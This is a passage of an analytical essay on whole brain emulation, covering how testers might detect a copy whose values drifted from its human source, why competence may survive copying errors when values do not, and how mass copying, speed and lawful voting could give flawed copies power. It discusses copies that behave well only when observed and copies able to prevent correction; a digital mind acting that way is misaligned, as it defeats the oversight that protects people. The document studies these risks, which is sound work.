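Testers could examine an emulation in ways they could never examine a human. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines saving an emulation's state and then subjecting copies of it to exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software. Any other copy made from that state would start with the same loyalties, so one thorough investigation could cover them all. Each run would also start with no memory of earlier tests, so the copy could not learn what the testers were looking for.

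*The Impact of Running People on Computers* describes controlled trials in which both groups are the same person. For example, testers could tell the nurse's copy in one run that nobody will ever learn whether she donated, and in another that her employer will be told. Everything else would be identical, so a consistent difference in her donations over many such pairs of runs would have to come from her belief about who would find out. This would show how much of the copy's generosity is a wish for approval, but testers would still need a record of the nurse's private giving to know whether the copy matched her.

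Engineers could also run the same brain data at different levels of detail. For example, they could shorten the simulation's time step, though Linssen and Koene note that halving it typically doubles the computation required. If a copy refuses a bribe only when the steps are long, its honesty is partly an artefact of the simulation. If it refuses however short they are, the time step is probably not causing the refusal. Engineers could vary the number of compartments in each neuron or the precision of each synapse's strength in the same way. These tests do not require the source, but they cannot reveal an error that every version shares, such as a receptor that the scan missed.

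Finally, testers could record the activity of every simulated neuron, which nobody can do in a living person. Linssen and Koene raise this as a threat to privacy, because software might be able to decode an emulation's memories and mental states. The same software might help to expose a lie. Testers could check whether the copy's neural activity when it professes pity resembles its activity when it believes it is alone with someone in pain. However, neuroscientists cannot yet generally decode what patterns of spikes mean, and testers could tell whether the copy's pity resembled the nurse's only if someone had recorded her brain activity.

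If emulations can suffer, repeating a frightening test thousands of times would cause a great deal of suffering. A project that took this risk seriously would have to limit its tests of fear and distress, even though those tests might be among the most informative.

### Practising on animals and artificial tissue

Researchers could first check their methods on animals, whose neurons they can record and stimulate much more freely. In the McGovern Institute article, Davy Deng, a doctoral student in the same laboratory as Brown, recommends starting with the roundworm. Deng would supplement the worm's wiring diagram with the chemical signature of each connection and images of the whole animal as it behaves.

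In their survey, Zanichelli and colleagues describe an "embodied Turing test" that Zador and colleagues proposed in 2023. A virtual animal passes if observers cannot distinguish it from a real one as it explores new places, responds to threats and learns tasks. For instance, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this more of a concept than a finished benchmark, and they recommend a suite of tests that would also include predicting neural activity and comparing how the model and the animal respond when researchers switch particular neurons on or off.

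A blind trial could test more directly whether a method preserves a motive. Meadow voles do not usually prefer their partners, but males given extra vasopressin receptors did. Researchers could give an emulation team brains from treated and untreated voles without revealing which were which. If the method worked, only the emulated voles with extra receptors should prefer their partners. A team that scanned only the wiring would probably fail this test.

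Repeated trials would show how reliable the method was. After 59 successes in a row, researchers could be 95% confident that it failed on fewer than 5% of such voles, but that would still leave considerable doubt about any one copy. The result also might not carry over to humans, because voles have no considered principles to lose and a human brain may depend on details that matter little in a vole's.

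Even in a well-studied animal, nobody knows exactly what every circuit does, so nobody can fully check a reconstruction's accuracy. Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge* avoids this problem by using artificial tissue. Software generates a virtual circuit whose structure and function the organisers know completely, and produces the kind of data a laboratory might collect from it. Participants use the data to build a working model, which the organisers compare with the original circuit.

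Carboncopies' *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits* describes the comparison, in which the most important question is whether the model still performs the original circuit's function. Participants also receive a score for the accuracy of their wiring and a list of changes that would correct it. They can practise on simple circuits. One has seven neurons and spikes when exactly one of its two inputs is active, another stores seven positions in a maze, and a third briefly holds a pattern in memory.

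A method that fails on seven neurons is unlikely to work on 86 billion, so the Challenge could eliminate bad methods with little effort. Success on seven neurons is weaker evidence that a method would work on a whole brain. Carboncopies is almost certain that some of its assumptions about how neurons encode information are wrong or incomplete. It suggests treating the artificial tissue as if it came from a newly discovered species, perhaps one related to humans or to a familiar animal.

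None of the circuits it lists produces hunger, reward or any other motive. The organisers could add one that does, such as a circuit that triggers movement toward food only when an internal hunger signal is high, and see whether participants could recover it from data that omitted the receptors. This would test one part of copying a simple want. They could not do the same for the nurse's principle about helping strangers, because nobody knows what form such a principle takes in a brain.

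### Does checking a copy require understanding it?

Any detailed comparison between a copy and a brain will reveal mismatches, and someone will have to decide which of them matter. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes argues that this requires knowing what the mismatched part does. Suppose that simulated neurons of one type respond 10% too weakly to some chemical. Engineers can probably leave the error alone if they know that these neurons only help to control blinking, but they should fix it if they know that the neurons make the nurse respond to a child's cry. If they don't know what the neurons do, they can't tell how serious the error is. Byrnes adds that even when a model seems to match, nobody can be sure the match is close enough without knowing the part's function.

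Byrnes quotes a passage from *The Idea of the Brain*, which he says he has not checked, as evidence that working from the parts upwards is difficult. According to the passage, researchers have studied the few dozen neurons that produce the lobster's stomach rhythms for decades and still cannot fully explain how they do it. Those researchers knew what rhythms to expect, but a team copying the nurse would not know in advance what she would do in most situations.

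The member of the "Lo-Fi" group who replied to Byrnes's post thinks such understanding is unnecessary, because if a copy trained on behaviour behaves correctly, nobody needs to interpret a mismatch in its chemistry. This is reasonable for behaviour that testers can observe. But the imaginary copy of the nurse that gave partly to impress an audience also matched every recording. Matching behaviour is least reassuring about choices that testers can't stage, which are the ones where people would most want to trust a copy.

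The Carboncopies Foundation wants an internal comparison of the animal and its copy, both while the animal performs a task and while it does not. This comparison could expose a copy that behaves correctly through the wrong mechanism, but testers would still have to decide which internal differences matter.

Linssen and Koene suggest comparing a copy with versions that have different settings, which would partly solve the problem. Engineers could do this for any part they did not understand, varying a doubtful setting across its plausible range and repeating the tests of values each time. Researchers could have found the faulty smell cells in the simulated fly this way, without a complete theory of its brain. If the nurse's copy made the same choices across the whole range, the exact setting would probably matter less.

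However, engineers can vary only what their model contains. A model built from a wiring diagram alone has no setting for a chemical that travels outside the synapses. If leaving out that chemical changed how the copy responded to a child's cry, the engineers would probably notice only if they already knew how the living circuit worked or happened to test the copy with a crying child.

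## When is an imperfect copy a new and dangerous agent?

Tests may miss a change in a copy's values, but many such changes would do little harm. A copy too confused to finish a sentence is no threat, whatever its values. The concern is a copy that still has its source's abilities but no longer shares its source's values.

### Four outcomes

Errors could leave an emulation in any of four conditions, though they shade into one another.

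| Outcome | Abilities | Values | An error that might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not function | Absent | Absent | Too much excitation throughout the brain |
| Impaired | Reduced | Perhaps intact, but the copy cannot act on them reliably | Learning rules that fail to store new memories |
| Capable, with a changed character | Mostly intact | Human, but not the source's | Wrong receptor levels in a reward circuit |
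| Capable, with alien aims | Mostly intact | Unlike any human's | No steering circuits, and a reward signal of the engineers' own choosing |

Bostrom compares a non-functioning emulation to an unconscious brain having a seizure. djbinder worries more about impairment, and thinks it quite possible that uploading would produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". An impaired copy could still hurt people, as drunk drivers do, but its condition would be fairly obvious and it would struggle to carry out a long plan.

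Some patients with brain damage keep their intelligence but behave differently, which shows that a capable person can acquire a different character. There is no such clear precedent for alien aims, because patients who became reckless, cold or compulsive still wanted recognisably human things. This is only mildly reassuring, since a person who loses the hypothalamus and brainstem dies, whereas an emulation without them might run. Bostrom's "distorted" emulation is of this kind.

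A copy might also develop aims that nobody gave it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an emulation based on scans of thousands of volunteers, with many of her settings at the average. At first she can hardly be said to have beliefs or desires. Later she becomes intelligent enough that safety rules require her makers to find out what she wants, so they secretly place her in virtual situations where her values conflict with humanity's interests. Because Emma has no single source, her makers cannot compare her values with those of an original person.

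An imperfect copy could go from useless to capable abruptly. Bostrom points out that if accurate neuron models are the last piece to be developed, an emulation might do nothing sensible until engineers fix the final fault, and then suddenly become coherent. The engineers would have had no half-working versions in which to study its motives.

### Why ability might survive when values do not

Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The two are harder to separate in brains, since the same circuit may contribute to both. But ordinary engineering could still produce a capable copy with the wrong goals, because poor performance is much easier to notice than wrong goals are.

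In a hypothetical example, an early version of the nurse's copy has 100 faults. Sixty affect only its abilities, 20 affect only its values, and 20 affect both. By testing the copy's work, engineers find and fix 95% of the faults that affect its abilities. That leaves 24 faults, of which 21 affect its values. The repairs have reduced the number of faults that affect values from 40 to 21, but the share has risen from 40% to 88%, and the copy is now competent enough to act on its faulty values. If more of the faults had affected both, fixing the copy's abilities would have done more to fix its values.

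The most dangerous omissions are probably those that affect the circuits behind drives and rewards but leave the knowledge and skills in the cortex intact. Tests of how well the copy works today can also miss errors that build up slowly, such as slightly wrong learning rules. An error that affects the whole brain is more likely to ruin the copy's abilities too, so a crude copy might be safer than a much better one with a single gap in its drive and reward circuits. In the simulated fly, random damage to half the neurons crippled the animal, while the loss of one region left it walking well but indifferent to odours.

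### Hanson's case for robustness

Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* describes a society of emulations, expects them to remain capable despite a good deal of error. He argues that evolution had to keep the brain's signals separate from the many other physical events inside it, so engineers could ignore most of its physical details.

In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, Hanson cites the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears, which work without reproducing all the physics of a real ear. Brains also keep working after a blow to the head or a moderate dose of drugs.

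Hanson was replying to the writer Tim Lee, who had argued that natural systems have no blueprint to show which details matter. Lee expected small errors in a simulated brain to grow, as they do in long-range weather forecasts. Hanson answered that brains, unlike the weather, evolved to process signals. In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee (2011) turned to proteins, which biologists understand in detail but could not then reliably predict how they fold. AI systems have since learned to predict the shapes of most proteins by training on many thousands of known structures, but nobody has a comparable set of human brains with known behaviour.

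Even if the weather comparison holds, a copy could keep its source's values. A climate model can get the average rainfall right even though it cannot predict whether it will rain on a particular day 50 years from now. Similarly, the nurse's copy needs her dispositions, but it need not make the same remark at the same moment as she would. Those dispositions could survive many small errors that average out. But a wrong setting that pushes every decision in the same direction is more like a mistake about the strength of sunlight, which would change the climate the model predicts.

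The physicist Richard Jones thinks that an emulation would need molecular detail. In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Hanson says that most people who consider emulation possible expect scans to include substantial chemical detail, and he does not claim that a wiring diagram is enough. He adds that evolution, like human engineers, creates modules, such as organs, and that the brain's randomness would be easy to imitate.

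His argument about ability is reasonable, but he sets the bar at economic usefulness. He writes that the equivalent of "human brains on mild drugs" would be good enough to replace most workers. Some patients on dopamine agonists might meet that standard while gambling away their savings. If Hanson is right that competence is robust to copying errors, a flawed copy is more likely to be competent, and so more likely to be dangerous. The artificial ear is also an imperfect precedent, because its user's living brain can learn to interpret the odd signals, while a complete emulation has no original brain to adapt to its faults.

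### Would losing one value ruin everything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Value is Fragile* that losing a single human value could make a future worthless. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another might want the feeling of having helped a friend, but not care whether it had helped anyone. Yudkowsky claims that more than one such loss would be this bad, but not that every loss would be.

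He doesn't expect an intelligent mind to notice the problem and correct it. Any efficient agent has to explore its options, but most would explore only until they found a good one and then keep choosing it. Humans enjoy novelty for its own sake because of the peculiar way they evolved, and a mind that had lost that enjoyment would have no motive to get it back.

A small example shows when the argument works. Suppose the worth of a life is its pleasure multiplied by its variety, and the nurse has ten units of effort to divide between them. She divides them evenly, which gives 5 × 5 = 25. Her copy cares only about pleasure. If it can shift only one unit from variety to pleasure, the result is 6 × 4 = 24, a loss of 4%. If it has complete control, it shifts all five, and the result is 10 × 0 = 0. But if pleasure and variety add instead of multiplying, the copy does no damage, because 10 + 0 =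 5 + 5. The harm depends on how much power the copy has and on whether more of one good thing can make up for the loss of another.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a more general version of this problem in the essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*. Two agents with slightly different values usually agree about familiar situations. But if one of them searches a far larger range of possibilities for the outcome it values most, the other may value that outcome no more than a random one. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who writes that nearly all moral systems favour giving to charity and oppose stealing from the poor, yet would create completely different worlds if someone took them to extremes.

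Carlsmith then points out that this reasoning also applies to other people. Some of his friends would be content to repeat the best experience endlessly, or to live happily inside a simulation, so by Yudkowsky's standard they too would ruin the future. If tiny differences were fatal, each of us would have to fear everyone else, and even our own future selves after a book had slightly changed our minds. Carlsmith takes this as a reason to question the premises. He thinks a great many humans would do far better with the future than an AI that turned everything into paperclips, the field's stock example of a worthless goal.

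Katja Grace, an AI researcher, is also sceptical of extreme fragility. Her post *But exactly how complex and fragile* compares human values to human faces, which machine learning can imitate convincingly despite their complexity. A commenter replied that an agent trying to maximise something would find and exploit the errors in its model of morality, much as people can construct images that fool a face-recognition system. The commenter thought that Grace's optimism rested mostly on the possibility of correcting mistakes along the way. Such correction is possible for a copy that works under supervision, but much less likely for one that can prevent it.

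### Beyond the normal range of people

Everyday experience supports the more relaxed view. People differ widely in generosity, courage and honesty, yet most are safe to live among. If copying errors only turned the nurse into another ordinary person, the copy would probably be tolerable.

But most people are decent when they need one another and others can punish them. Bostrom doubts that anyone could easily predict how even an exceptionally virtuous person would act with superhuman intelligence and a chance to dominate the world. djbinder has the same doubt about a perfect emulation.

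A copying error could also produce a mind outside the human range, even if each part of its brain looked normal. For example, suppose one setting controls the strength of a drive and another controls the strength of the signal that restrains it. If the two have a correlation of 0.95 across people, strong drives nearly always come with strong restraint. A scan of an average person that made the drive one standard deviation too strong and the restraint one standard deviation too weak would leave each setting within the normal range, but people would almost never have that combination.

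Neither setting is unusual on its own, since about a third of people are at least that far from the average on any one trait. But among people, the gap between the two has a standard deviation of only √(2 × 0.05), or about 0.32, and the copy's gap of 2 is more than six times that. If the settings follow bell curves, fewer than one person in a billion has a gap so large.

The simulated lobster circuits suggest that brains may contain many settings that compensate for one another. Independent copying errors would break those pairings, so engineers could measure every setting, find each one within the human range, and still have built a mind unlike any person's. The decency of ordinary people is therefore little evidence about how such a copy would behave. The copy would not have to be dangerous, though, because an unusual combination of settings might make it timid or stop it from functioning.

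### Copying, speed and power

An employer who is satisfied with one emulation can copy it. In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson gives the example of training one emulation to be a good lawyer and then making a billion copies. He thinks an economy of emulations could double every month. If the number of copies doubled as fast, a fault that took a year to discover would by then be in about 4,000 times as many copies.

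Copying also weakens the protection against bad character that comes from people checking one another. If a hospital board had nine unrelated members, each with a 10% chance of being willing to take a certain bribe, the chance that at least five would take it would be about 1 in 1,100. If the members were copies of one person and all responded alike, the chance would be 1 in 10.

Speed gives a copy more time to act before anyone notices. *The Age of Em* considers emulations that run at 1,000 times human speed. One of them could do five and a half years of planning in a two-day weekend. djbinder puts the limit at about five times human speed, which would give it about ten days.

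Limited hardware might slow this at first. djbinder estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips and cost roughly $40,000 an hour to run. On that estimate, all the AI chips expected to exist at the end of 2027 could run only about 5,000 emulations. A billion copies would require vastly more or cheaper computing, so people might have time to find faults while there were still few copies.

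Copies could become powerful without breaking any laws. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses mass-produced digital minds whose claims to resources and influence might be superhumanly strong. If every emulation had a vote, a million copies that cared slightly less than their source about old people could lawfully cut their pensions. Hanson has argued that people should worry less about the values of future robots than about whether humans and robots share laws acceptable to both. Shared laws already let people with different values live together, but they work less well if one person's copies can rewrite them.

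### Changing a copy on purpose

People might also alter a copy deliberately. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes imagines an opaque file that perfectly simulates a very smart, kind person and can do nothing else. Random changes mostly break it. Byrnes would welcome such a file, because people could run many fast copies and let them work patiently on making AI safe.

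If engineers understood how the emulation worked, they could use it in the same way, but they could also give it ten times as many cortical neurons and replace its innate drives with a single drive to maximise a company's share price. Byrnes thinks a secret project with good controls might refrain from this, but that people would try all sorts of dangerous experiments if the methods became public. Unfortunately, he also thinks the opaque file is not achievable. The understanding that engineers need to check and repair a copy would also let someone rewrite its motives.

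An opaque copy might be easier to alter than Byrnes's example suggests, because not all changes are random. *The Age of Em* assumes that nobody could usefully reorganise an emulation's mind, but it allows a limited set of tweaks. Bostrom suggests adjusting an emulation's motives with the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs.

Such drugs could repair a copying error. If the scan left the nurse's copy far more anxious than she was, a simulated drug might bring its anxiety back to her level. An employer could use the same method to make the copy obedient, without understanding how the method worked. The employer could save the copy's state, try 1,000 chemical settings, and keep the one that made it work hardest with the fewest complaints. Hanson observes that people on moderate doses of drugs can still do most jobs, which implies that many of these settings would leave the copy employable.

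Bostrom expects ethical objections to slow research on emulations' motives. He worries that engineers might then make emulations far more intelligent before anyone has adequately tested or adjusted their goals, and that less scrupulous teams might take the lead.

As a precaution, he proposes giving each enhancement to a few copies first. A panel of unenhanced copies would examine them and approve the enhancement for wider use only if it had not corrupted them. The panel could catch damage from the enhancement, but it would be much less likely to catch an error in the original scan, because its members would have the same error.

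### A threshold, or only degrees?

Ability may have something like a threshold, as in Bostrom's example of an emulation that suddenly becomes coherent. Values could instead deteriorate gradually, with the copy a little less honest or a little less kind at each lower level of accuracy. If the accuracy needed for ability is lower than the accuracy needed for values, better copying could at first make things worse. These invented figures show how:

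| Quality of the copy | Chance that it is capable | Chance that a capable copy has badly altered values | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Medium | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| High | 99% | 5% | 5% |

On these figures, a project that runs out of money halfway is far more dangerous than one that never starts or one that finishes. But the result depends heavily on how closely values and ability are linked. If only 10% of capable medium-quality copies had badly altered values, the 40% would fall to 8%, and stopping halfway would be only slightly more dangerous than finishing.

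Nobody has the data to replace these figures with real ones. In the compressed language models, ethics scores tended to fall along with ability, but safety scores did not.

If values had a sharp threshold too, a regulator could set one standard of accuracy and approve every emulation that met it. If values are preserved only by degrees, the standard should depend on what the copy will be able to do. In the example of pleasure and variety, the same missing value caused a 4% loss when the copy could change little and a total loss when it had complete control. A copy of the nurse could be accurate enough to work on a supervised ward but not nearly accurate enough to run the hospital, and making a million more of it would need an even stricter standard.
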